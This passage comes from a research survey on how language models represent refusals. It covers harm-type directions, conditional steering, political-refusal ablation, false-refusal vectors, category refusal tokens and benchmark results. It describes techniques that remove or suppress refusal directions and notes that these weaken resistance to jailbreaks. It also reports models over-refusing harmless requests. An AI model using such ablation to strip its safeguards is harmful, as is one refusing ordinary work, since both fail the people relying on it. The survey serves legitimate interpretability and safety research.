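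The 55 directions also don't seem to be refusal directions. When Shah and colleagues removed all of them at five layers, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%. Removing directions that refusals depend on should have lowered it. Some of the subtypes, such as tax planning, are not obviously harmful. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* used the same collection of prompts but kept only seven of its eleven main categories, because the models refused the others too rarely.

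The comparison of seven harm types in Olmo 3 7B has a similar weakness. Maruyama and Pace computed each direction from 1,000 harmful prompts and followed it through 39 stages of training. The pattern of similarities between directions, with privacy as the clearest outlier, was already visible before training. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, so at that stage the pattern can only come from features of the prompts, such as their vocabulary or sentence structure. Training changed the similarities considerably at first, but these features could still have contributed to them afterward.

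### One refusal vector with several triggers

If harm type mainly affects recognition, it should be possible to detect the type separately and cause every refusal in the same way. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such a system. It uses one vector v that causes refusals and a condition vector c for each type of request. In its simplest form, the rule is:

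- **If |cos(x, c)| > θ:** x′ = x + αv
- **Otherwise:** x′ = x

The threshold θ sets how closely a request must match the condition. Suppose the invented three-entry model refuses two kinds of request, weapons and fraud, and c is the weapons direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine with c is 0.95 for the average weapons request, 0.64 for the average fraud request and 0.57 for the average harmless one. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule would add the refusal vector only to the weapons request. Lee and colleagues searched for the best layer and threshold in real models, and sometimes the best rule was to refuse when the similarity was below the threshold.

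They first tested a condition for harmful requests in general, on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Lee and colleagues next made separate conditions for hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, legal opinions and health advice. They rewrote each of 1,300 everyday instructions to fit every category, which kept differences in the prompts' source small. With these conditions, they could make a model refuse only chosen categories, such as hate speech and legal opinions. They could also reverse a condition to make a model answer one category and refuse the rest. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, whose prompts were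 closer in meaning to the other categories.

Lee and colleagues computed the refusal vector from harmless instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter, by comparing replies that begin with a refusal to replies that begin with agreement, so the vector contains no information about harm types. Its success shows that a model can refuse all harm types without a separate refusal direction for each.

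This experiment doesn't show that models normally work this way. The researchers added the detectors from outside and did not compute and compare refusal directions for each category. The detectors also use the average activation over the whole prompt, so they may respond to its topic. The same method could presumably detect questions about cooking, but that wouldn't mean the model has a separate way of refusing them.

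### Five harm types in an informal experiment

The forum post that described separate "harm" and "policy" directions in Llama-2-7b-chat also compared five harm types. For each one, the experimenters wrote 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts by hand. These are the cosines between the resulting directions:

| | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy breach | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
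| Cybercrime | | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | | | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Privacy breach | | | | 0.76 |

The refusal directions for weapons and cybercrime form one group, and those for self-harm, privacy and fraud form another. The average cosine similarity is 0.72 within the groups and 0.35 between them. Similarity in subject matter doesn't explain the grouping well, since self-harm and fraud are the closest pair while cybercrime and fraud are far apart.

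The six cosines between the groups are almost equal, so one common factor may separate them, possibly the layer. The experimenters took each direction from the layer where it worked best, which ranged from 10 to 12, and directions from different layers tend to be less alike. The experimenters do not list the layer for each harm type. The harm and policy directions, which have a cosine of 0.35, also came from different layers (12 and 13).

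The experimenters also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component explained about 57% of the variance, and they interpreted it as a core refusal direction with domain-specific directions around it. But the analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which removes whatever all five directions share. If we do this with the published cosines, treating the directions as equally long, the first component explains 57% of the variance and separates the two groups. The shared core is the subtracted average, which accounts for about 60% of the directions' total squared length, so the cosines do support a substantial common part.

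The experimenters could not explain why Llama-2-7b-chat still rejected policy requests after they removed the harm direction. The model may have had nothing to disclose, because the policy prompts asked for things like secret refusal keywords and internal debug commands, which probably don't exist. A model that no longer refuses on safety grounds could still reply that it has no such commands.

### Political refusals

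For politics, there is behavioural evidence from a much larger model. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model that avoids many questions about Chinese politics. They computed a direction from politically sensitive prompts that the model refused and ordinary prompts that it answered, then subtracted it while the model generated text. They measured the effect on 340 political prompts and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

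In the best version, political refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82%, while refusals on JailbreakBench stayed at 99%. The other versions lost some safety:

| Model | Method | Prompts used for the direction | Political refusals, before → after | JailbreakBench refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | Weighted and adjusted | Broad mixture | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 80B | Weighted and adjusted | About China only | 92.35% → 47.35% | 99% → 90% |
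| 80B | Difference in means | Broad mixture | 92.35% → 58.82% | 99% → 92% |
| 80B | Difference in means | About China only | 92.35% → 33.24% | 99% → 81% |
| 4B, reasoning | Weighted and adjusted | Broad mixture | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, standard | Weighted and adjusted | Broad mixture | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

The weighted and adjusted method gives more weight to prompts the model refuses firmly and reduces the influence of dimensions along which answered prompts vary a lot. The broad mixture adds mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, so the direction is less likely to capture what is merely unusual about political questions.

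García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the 80B model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the 4B models compress them into similar representations, but their results don't isolate the effect of size. The 80B model lost about as much safety with the plain difference in means and the prompts about China as the 4B reasoning model did with the better method, for a similar level of political refusals. Frank also found a cosine of 0.06 between political and safety directions in Yi-1.5-9B, so a model may not need 80 billion parameters to separate the two.

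Even the best version doesn't prove that political and safety refusals use different mechanisms. Political refusals may simply be weaker, so that a moderate intervention removes them but not refusals of harmful requests. Removing safety refusals while political refusals remain would rule this out, but the study did not include that test.

Political refusals also differ from safety refusals in form. The model often responds to political questions by repeating the government's position or changing the subject without openly declining, and the language model that classified the replies counted these as refusals. Part of what the steering removed may therefore be a tendency to evade, which the model rarely shows with harmful requests.

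Pushing the 80B model in the opposite direction was less selective. The refusal rate for questions about world politics rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. A push strong enough to make the model refuse every political question also made it refuse most general ones.

Selective effects also occur outside politics. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that they could suppress refusal on one dangerous topic while other refusals remained.

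### How little is known about privacy

Only two of these studies computed a direction for privacy, and their results differ. In the forum experiment on Llama 2, privacy was close to fraud (cosine 0.76) and far from weapons. In Maruyama and Pace's comparison, financial crime was close to drugs and weapons, and privacy was the outlier.

Neither result is strong. The forum experiment used 20 harmful privacy prompts and one model. Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 prompts, but chose them by the dataset's harm label, whether or not the model refused them. Their privacy direction may therefore capture how the model recognises these requests, or just how people word them, rather than refusal. Even in the untrained network, it separated privacy requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, including after a language model had rewritten the test prompts with different vocabulary.

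The other studies cover privacy even less. Lee and colleagues used it only as one of four new categories for testing conditions made from other topics, and privacy is not among the seven categories in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. None of these studies removed a privacy direction and counted how many refusals of weapons or hate speech requests stopped.

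## Are mistaken refusals of harmless requests a category of their own?

When a user asked how to kill the lights in a room, Llama-2-7B-chat refused to help with "violent activities". If mistaken refusals like this one have their own direction, a developer could remove it without weakening warranted refusals. Models' activations differ between mistaken and warranted refusals, but the size of the difference varies widely between studies. However, mistaken refusals don't seem to share one direction, and reducing them usually makes models easier to jailbreak, which means using a specially written prompt to trick them into answering harmful requests.

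### The geometry of mistaken refusals

Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they were refused. They then computed two directions with the same starting point:

- **Warranted refusal:** mean(refused harmful) − mean(answered harmless)
- **Mistaken refusal:** mean(refused harmless) − mean(answered harmless)

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for mistaken and warranted refusals had an average cosine of only about 0.10. The mistaken-refusal direction was also less stable. When Joad and colleagues recomputed each direction from different samples, the average cosine between the recomputed versions was 0.77 for mistaken refusals and 0.92 for warranted ones.

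Sampling noise doesn't explain the low overlap. Correcting for it gives 0.10 ÷ √(0.77 × 0.92) = 0.12, so the two directions are still close to perpendicular. The shared starting point doesn't explain it either, since subtracting the same average tends to make two directions more alike.

The "over-refusal" direction in the eleven-category matrix probably comes from XSTest's unsafe prompts, so its cosine of 0.632 with the general safety direction doesn't measure the overlap between mistaken and warranted refusals.

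Joad and colleagues did compute a true mistaken-refusal direction from XSTest, using the 23 safe prompts that were refused. These are its cosines, and those of XSTest's warranted-refusal direction, with the directions from their large training pool:

| | Warranted, large pool | Mistaken, large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted, XSTest | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken, XSTest | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The two warranted-refusal directions are similar, but the two mistaken-refusal directions have little in common. XSTest's mistaken-refusal direction is much closer to the pool's warranted-refusal direction than to the pool's mistaken-refusal direction. An estimate from 23 prompts is noisy, but the noise should lower both cosines in the bottom row by about the same proportion.

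One possible reason is that XSTest's safe prompts are worded like unsafe ones, so the model may refuse both because of the same words. The labels in the large pool may also matter. Joad and colleagues do not say whether Gemma itself refused those prompts or whether the labels came with the data. If Gemma would have answered many of the "refused" harmless prompts, the direction computed from them would be weak evidence about refusal. This could also explain the conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless requests a model refuses resemble refused harmful ones just before the reply.

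Safety training may create many separate causes of mistaken refusal. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful training examples. For example, removing the mention of a bomb from "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" leaves an ordinary request for a tutorial. In the models' activations, harmless requests that were refused lay closer to these leftover phrases than those that were answered. If each mistaken refusal depends on the particular phrases in the request, we would expect different collections of prompts to give different refusal directions.

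### The false-refusal vector of 2024

The first attempt to remove mistaken refusals in this way came before most of the work on categories. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, computed a false-refusal vector from 128 ordinary instructions and 128 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse. They computed a true-refusal vector from harmful requests in the same way. They then ablated each one from Llama-2-7B-chat:

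| Vector removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, separated from true refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Removing the original false-refusal vector also made the model answer nearly half of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of this vector, w, that lies along the true-refusal direction, v:

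w′ = w − λ(w · v)v

Here v has length 1. With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to v, so ablating w′ does not change how far an activation extends along v. In the invented three-entry model, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.64, so w′ = (−0.384, 0.288, 0.6), and the dot product of w′ and v is 0.

The separated vector reduced mistaken refusals in all five models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of requests answered before and after the ablation. The XSTest column covers 66 safe prompts that Llama-2-7B-chat was especially inclined to refuse, and JailbreakBench contains harmful requests:

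| Model | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, safe | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 4 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 5 → 5 |

Another table in the paper gives 57.6% instead of 42.4% for Llama 2 7B on XSTest. The two figures add up to 100%, so one may be the percentage refused.

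The vector worked best on prompts from the collection it came from. In Gemma, the improvement on XSTest was one prompt out of 66. We would expect this pattern if different collections have different mistaken-refusal directions. Many mistaken refusals remained. Llama 2 70B still refused about 70% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

Some of the remaining refusals seem to depend on the part that mistaken and warranted refusals share. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 1, the model refused. With λ = 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the shared part in the vector, it stopped refusing but warned that losing their heads could harm the fish's health. With λ = 0.6, it gave full instructions. But lowering λ also made the models answer harmful requests more often, with a slow increase in Llama 2 13B and a faster one in the three smaller models.

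### Separate mechanism or weaker refusals?

The selective effect doesn't prove that mistaken refusals have their own mechanism, because models may refuse harmless requests less firmly than harmful ones. A small general drop in refusal would then affect the harmless requests first. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for Llama 2 13B. If this explanation is right, the same intervention should also stop refusals of harmful requests that a model is close to answering.

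In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of reducing over-refusal, including the method from 2024, in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included harmful requests in the examples used to build the interventions so that the models would keep refusing them. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 disguised ones, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests.

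Most of the methods made the models answer more harmless requests. The share of safe responses to plain harmful requests changed little, by between −10 and +5 percentage points. For jailbreaks, that share fell by 5 to 30 points with every model and method. For example, the 2024 method raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 43% to 100%. The model's share of safe responses fell only from 97% to 94% for plain harmful requests, but from 55% to 30% for jailbreaks.

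In general, the methods that reduced over-refusal the most also weakened resistance to jailbreaks the most. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak prompts make harmful requests look harmless to the model, so an intervention meant for harmless requests also affects disguised harmful ones. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations at layer 20, disguised harmful requests lay closer to harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé did not test whether this similarity causes the loss of safety.

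These results fit the idea that mistaken refusals are just weaker refusals, but they don't rule out a separate mechanism. A model might have a crude mechanism that reacts to suspicious wording, which would cause mistaken refusals but also block some disguised harmful requests that a more careful check would miss. Removing it would make jailbreaks easier even if most warranted refusals used a different mechanism.

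A better test would compare harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses equally firmly. Wang and colleagues already measured something close to firmness, the probability that a reply begins with a word such as "Sorry". If mistaken refusals are just weaker than correct ones, ablating the separated vector should stop both kinds equally often in the matched sets. If mistaken refusals have their own mechanism, ablation should mainly stop refusals of harmless requests.

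Steering can also reduce refusals of plain harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering towards general compliance made every model refuse fewer harmful requests, especially Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One likely cause is that the steering vectors overlap with the direction for warranted refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits unrelated to refusal and found that removing this overlap from the vectors reduced their effect on jailbreaks.

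### Does the direction depend on the task?

Maskey and colleagues argue that mistaken refusals have a different direction for each task. They put texts inside tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). One prompt is a request to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas at home. They consider a refusal here mistaken because translation is a harmless task, whatever the text. In XSTest, by contrast, the user's question is itself harmless.

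Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate depended heavily on the task. It was 37% for translation, 28% for sentiment analysis and 24% for picking out keywords, but below 2% for labelling parts of speech or shuffling words.

In the middle layers, the activations mainly grouped by task. Mistakenly refused prompts stayed within their task's group instead of moving towards the refused harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues then computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture:

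| Model | Mistaken refusals | Warranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The difference is large only in Llama, and small samples may explain part of it. Three of Llama's tasks produced three or fewer mistaken refusals, and most of the others produced between 11 and 18. Directions estimated from so few prompts would vary between tasks even if the true direction were the same.

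The similarity between the directions for mistaken and warranted refusals also varies between models. On this larger set of tasks, their cosine similarity was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. The 0.41 mentioned earlier came from a smaller set of tasks in Llama. Joad and colleagues found 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, so across these results the two directions range from nearly perpendicular to nearly identical. The studies use different prompts and define mistaken refusals differently, so we can't attribute the whole range to the models.

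Maskey and colleagues also compared two interventions in Llama. One removed the general direction for harmful requests, and the other steered the model differently for each task:

| Intervention | Mistaken refusals | Warranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the general direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Steer by task | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

Steering by task was more selective and eliminated mistaken refusals in this test, but it also eliminated more than half of the warranted refusals. These results come from a single run with few prompts. Maskey and colleagues recommend such steering only for harmless tasks that the developer has specified in advance. A translation service could meet that condition, but a general assistant would first have to identify which task the user wants.

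## Can a model be trained to label its reasons for refusing?

A model can be trained to begin each reply with a label that states why it is refusing or that it will answer. A developer can then make one kind of refusal more or less common by changing how readily the model writes the label for it, without editing the model's activations. Jain and colleagues demonstrated this in *Refusal Tokens* (December 2024, later revised). Their labels control most categories separately, with little loss of accuracy. Learning to write different labels forces the model to represent the categories differently, so this result doesn't show that it did so before the training.

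### How category refusal tokens work

A category refusal token is a special token that a model learns to write before a refusal, to name the reason for it. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with five of them, one for each group in CoCoNot: humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate, safety and unsupported. They put the matching token before every response in the training data, using a sixth token, "respond", for ordinary answers. For the question about the dog's prednisone, a training response would start with the incomplete token and then ask what the dog weighs.

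The model learns the tokens in the same way as any other word. For each example, training penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose that in the training data, 80% of requests of a certain kind carry the safety token and 20% carry the respond token. If the model gives the safety token probability q, its average penalty is −0.8 ln(q) − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. The probabilities can therefore roughly measure how likely each label is, and a developer can set a cut-off on them.

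The labels come from the dataset. The model learns to predict which group CoCoNot's creators would put a request in, which may differ from whatever makes the model refuse. The token also comes before the reply and influences it:

P(reply | request) = sum over tokens of P(token | request) × P(reply | request, token)

A label that the model wrote after its reply could only describe the refusal, whereas a label at the start helps to cause it.

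### Category thresholding, step by step

A model normally tends to start with its most probable token. Category thresholding changes this rule for the tokens that a developer selects:

1. The developer selects one or more category tokens and sets a threshold, here 0.1.
2. The model reads the request and gives each token a probability.
3. If the most probable of the selected tokens is above the threshold, the model writes that token and the refusal follows.
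4. Otherwise, the model chooses its first token in the usual way.

These invented probabilities show the effect on two requests:

| Token | Dog's dose, weight missing | How to kill a Python process |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Incomplete | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Safety | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Unsupported | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Indeterminate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Humanizing | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without thresholding, the respond token has the highest probability for both questions, so the model explains how to kill the process but also invents a dose for the dog. If the developer applies a threshold of 0.1 to the incomplete token, the model asks for the dog's weight, because the token's probability for that question is 0.17. The model still answers the Python question, where the token's probability is only 0.03.

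If the developer selects only the safety token, the model also declines the dog question, because that token's probability of 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.1. The model would then probably give safety as the reason, even though it assigns a higher probability to "incomplete". Thresholding can therefore make a model give a less probable reason for refusing.

Jain and colleagues also trained a model with a single refusal token for all categories. In the invented example, this token would have the combined probability of the five category tokens, which is 0.38 for the dog question and 0.14 for the Python question. Both are above 0.1, so the model would refuse both questions.

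### What thresholding achieved

Jain and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the model's refusals were correct, and how many of the requests it should have refused it did refuse. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (2 × correct refusals + mistaken refusals + missed refusals).

Applying a threshold of 0.1 to two of the five category tokens raised the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model, from 0.935 to 0.946. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.119. With a single refusal token at the same threshold, that share was 0.228, almost twice as high.

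If these figures come from CoCoNot's standard test set, which has 1,001 requests the model should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer, mistaken refusals rose from 44 to 45. The F1 scores would then imply that correct refusals rose by about 22, from about 917 to about 939.

The comparison with the single token is less fair than it looks. One token that collects probability from five categories crosses 0.1 far more often than any one category token, and the category model had lower thresholds for only two of its five tokens. A developer using the single token would choose a higher threshold. Jain and colleagues recommend trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one that gives the highest F1 or an acceptable rate of mistaken refusals. A fairer test would set both models to the same rate of mistaken refusals and compare the requests they correctly refuse.

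Without thresholding, the category tokens did slightly worse than the single token, with an F1 of 0.935 against 0.940. On the same test set, with equal numbers of mistaken refusals, that difference would be about nine requests out of 1,001. Choosing among five reasons therefore reduces the model's performance only slightly, even though the categories overlap.

### Turning off one kind of refusal

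A developer can also suppress a token, which prevents the model from writing it. Jain and colleagues found that suppressing one category's token reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the others. Humanizing requests were the exception, because many of them, such as requests for stock tips, also fit another category.

When refusal categories overlap, removing one category's token may not stop the model from refusing. Suppose that, for a request for a stock tip, the model gives the humanizing token a probability of 0.55, unsupported 0.25, safety 0.10, respond 0.08, and the other two tokens 0.01 each. Without the humanizing token, unsupported is the most probable, so the model still refuses. If another request had probabilities of 0.70 for incomplete, 0.20 for respond, and 0.10 for everything else, removing the incomplete token would make respond the most probable, and the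 model would answer.

These results are more selective than most of the ablations in ordinary models. A developer who wants fewer safety refusals could suppress the safety token and still have the model ask for the dog's weight, provided it had recognised the missing weight as the problem. In Qwen-7B, by contrast, removing an effective safety direction also stopped about three quarters of the non-safety refusals.

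But suppression acts on the model's output, after the network has processed the request. Five tokens would let a developer control each category separately even if one internal signal made the model refuse and another only picked the label. So although selective suppression is good evidence that the model can tell the categories apart, it is weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism to refuse each one.

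### Teaching one refusal can cause others

When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about recent events, it also refused more requests of other kinds. They prevented this by also training it to answer similar questions. For example, a model trained to refuse "Who won last week's tournament?" might also be trained to answer "Who won the tournament twenty years ago?"

The added training examples all concerned recent events, but other kinds of refusal also increased. This suggests that training strengthened a mechanism that different kinds of refusal share. If refusals about recent events had their own mechanism, strengthening it should not have affected the others.

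That common part could be very simple, though. Suppose training doubles the odds of refusing every request. If the model refused a request 30% of the time, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, and the model now refuses it 46% of the time. A request with a 5% chance of refusal rises to about 9.5%. The model could produce this pattern by making apologetic openings more likely, whatever the request contains. The categories would then share a way of starting a refusal, but they might still differ in how the model decides that one is needed.

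A model trained only on refusals of questions about recent events can reduce its training loss by becoming more likely to refuse in general. Adding similar questions with answers prevents this spillover, because refusing those questions increases the loss. The model then has to rely on what separates the two sets, such as the date of the event.

This also limits how tightly the mechanism can link different kinds of refusal. If one control always moved them all at once, a model could not learn one kind in isolation, whatever the training data. The two results are consistent with a general tendency to refuse that is easy to strengthen, and more specific triggers that are available if the data require them.

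Spillover is a separate problem from overlap between activation directions. Steering and ablation act on a finished model, but training can build new connections. Two kinds of refusal could start out independent and become linked during training because the examples didn't distinguish between them.

### Directions in a token-trained model

Category tokens also give researchers a model whose refusals are labeled. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to those labels. They used the version of Llama 3 8B that Jain and colleagues had trained with several category tokens, on both refusals and similar but answerable requests. They computed a steering vector for each category and used the vectors in two ways, both meant to increase warranted refusals while reducing mistaken ones.

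The project page for *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* gives violence, illegal activity and self-harm as examples of token categories. But the model it lists has Jain and colleagues' five tokens, and one safety token covers all three examples. The directions therefore represent reasons for refusing and cannot show whether the model distinguishes weapons from hate speech.

**Categorical steering** relies on a linear probe that reads an activation x and estimates whether the model ought to refuse:

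- **Probe:** p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)), where w and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples
- **If p is above a cut-off:** x′ = x + αr, which pushes the model towards refusal
- **Otherwise:** x′ = x − αr, which pushes it away from refusal

Here r is the vector for the relevant category. The system resembles the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, except that it has a vector for each category and also steers in the opposite direction on harmless requests.

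The low-rank mixture combines the category vectors into a single intervention. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a direction with large natural variation can dominate a dot product even if it has little to do with refusal. To correct this, the method first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

How far apart two categories seem depends on whether the researcher whitens the activations first. In the invented three-entry model from the first section, the danger and missing-detail differences are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3), with a cosine of 0.64. Suppose activations normally vary twice as much along the second entry as along the other two. Whitening halves that entry, which gives (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3), and the cosine falls to 4/13, or 0.31.

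The next step turns the whitened vectors into an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular directions of length 1. The danger vector gives the first direction, (0.83, 0.55, 0). Removing the missing-detail vector's overlap with the danger vector and rescaling the rest gives the second, (−0.27, 0.40, 0.87). The second direction therefore represents only the part of missing details that doesn't overlap with danger.

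Finally, the method learns how to mix these directions. The published code computes the mixture as U(Vᵀz), where z is the activation. Vᵀ reduces z to a few numbers, and U turns those numbers into a push. If V contained one direction, U would also have a single column, u. If a harmful request scored 2 along V's direction and a harmless one scored −1, the pushes would be 2u and −u. The same operator would move the two requests' activations in opposite directions without a separate probe.

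Alagharu and colleagues train the operator with one penalty for refusing or answering wrongly and another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to discourage unwanted changes to the model's output. The divergence measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another.

The mixture offers less control than the tokens because it is one intervention for all categories. A developer cannot use it to make the model ask for missing details more often while leaving its safety refusals alone. Five category vectors also span at most five dimensions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that five-dimensional subspaces missed part of refusal in general contexts, in one Llama and one Qwen model. Those subspaces came from ordinary models and different prompts, but the result suggests that a five-way mixture may not cover every way of refusing.

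### Did steering improve the token-trained model?

It did on the seven benchmarks compared below. The scores come from Wizwand's *Over-refusal Evaluation on CoCoNot Contrast* (2026) and its companion pages. Wizwand is a website that collects benchmark scores from papers. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that the model refused:

| Requests | Token-trained model | With categorical steering | With the low-rank mixture |
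|---|---|---|---|
| **The model should refuse** | | | |
| CoCoNot | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| WildGuard, harmful | 59.0 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful | 20.5 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 87.0 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| **The model should answer** | | | |
| CoCoNot, similar but answerable | 11.9 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| WildGuard, harmless | 9.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| XSTest, safe | 28.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

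Both methods increased warranted refusals and reduced mistaken ones. Categorical steering was better at avoiding mistaken refusals, and the mixture was better on WildJailbreak and Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a responsible model should decline.

The largest gains partly reflect a weak starting point. Without steering, the token-trained model refused only 20.5% of the disguised harmful requests, compared with 77.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version, according to Wizwand. Even with the better of the two steering methods, the token-trained model still refused far fewer of these requests than Meta's model. The steered model did make fewer mistaken refusals. Wizwand lists 8.4% for Meta's model on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 3.6% for categorical steering.

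Goyal and Daumé found that reducing over-refusal usually made models easier to jailbreak, but here resistance to disguised requests improved as over-refusal fell. This is probably because these interventions respond to the request. A method that steers the model away from refusal on every request loses some warranted refusals. Categorical steering instead steers the model toward refusing the requests that its probe flags.

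But this also makes the benchmarks a poor test of the category directions. Suppose the probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose too that the model refuses 95% of any requests pushed towards refusal. Among requests pushed away from refusal, it refuses 20% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Then

- **Harmful requests refused:** 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%
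- **Harmless requests refused:** 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.7%

This calculation doesn't require more than one refusal vector. A good probe with a single general vector could produce the same improvement, and Lee and colleagues' conditional steering worked that way. To test whether the categories contribute anything, a researcher would have to keep the probe and either replace the five vectors with their average or assign them to the wrong categories.

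The CoCoNot score also doesn't show what happens to the non-safety refusals, because it combines all five groups of requests. By Wizwand's figures, categorical steering raised the score by 2.1 percentage points, or 21 of the 1,001 requests. The project page describes the probe as separating harmful from benign requests, and the question about the dog's dose is benign in that sense. If the probe classified it as benign, steering would push the model away from asking for the dog's weight. The high total shows that this did not happen on a large scale, but a gain among safety requests could have offset a loss among incomplete requests.

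### Transfer to related models

Alagharu and colleagues also applied the low-rank mixture, without further training, to two models with the same architecture. One is Llama 3 8B Instruct. The other is DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers. Neither went through Jain and colleagues' token training. The table gives the percentage refused before and after the intervention:

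| Requests | Llama 3 8B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **The model should refuse** | | |
| CoCoNot | 26.5 → 28.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 |
| WildGuard, harmful | 73.7 → 74.3 | 77.7 → 84.4 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful | 77.4 → 78.8 | 87.7 → 89.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 54.9 → 50.5 | 69.9 → 71.7 |
| **The model should answer** | | |
| CoCoNot, similar but answerable | 3.7 → 2.4 | 12.7 → 9.5 |
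| WildGuard, harmless | 11.2 → 5.1 | 39.1 → 33.7 |
| XSTest, safe | 8.4 → 11.2 | 28.0 → 23.6 |

The DeepSeek model improved on all seven benchmarks, most clearly on WildGuard's harmful requests, according to Wizwand's figures. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct were mixed. Wizwand reports that its mistaken refusals on WildGuard's harmless requests fell by more than half, but it wrongly refused 28 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 21. It also correctly refused 41 fewer of Do-Not-Answer's 939 prompts, based on Wizwand's figures. Alagharu and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across benchmarks, which is true of the token-trained model and the DeepSeek model, but not of Llama 3 8B Instruct on XSTest and Do-Not-Answer.

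Most of the other changes in Llama 3 8B Instruct are small. On CoCoNot, the intervention added 17 refusals to the model's original 265. So the mixture did not transfer the token-trained model's tendency to refuse incomplete or unsupported requests, although it somewhat changed how Llama 3 responded to harmless ones.

### Did training reveal the separation or create it?

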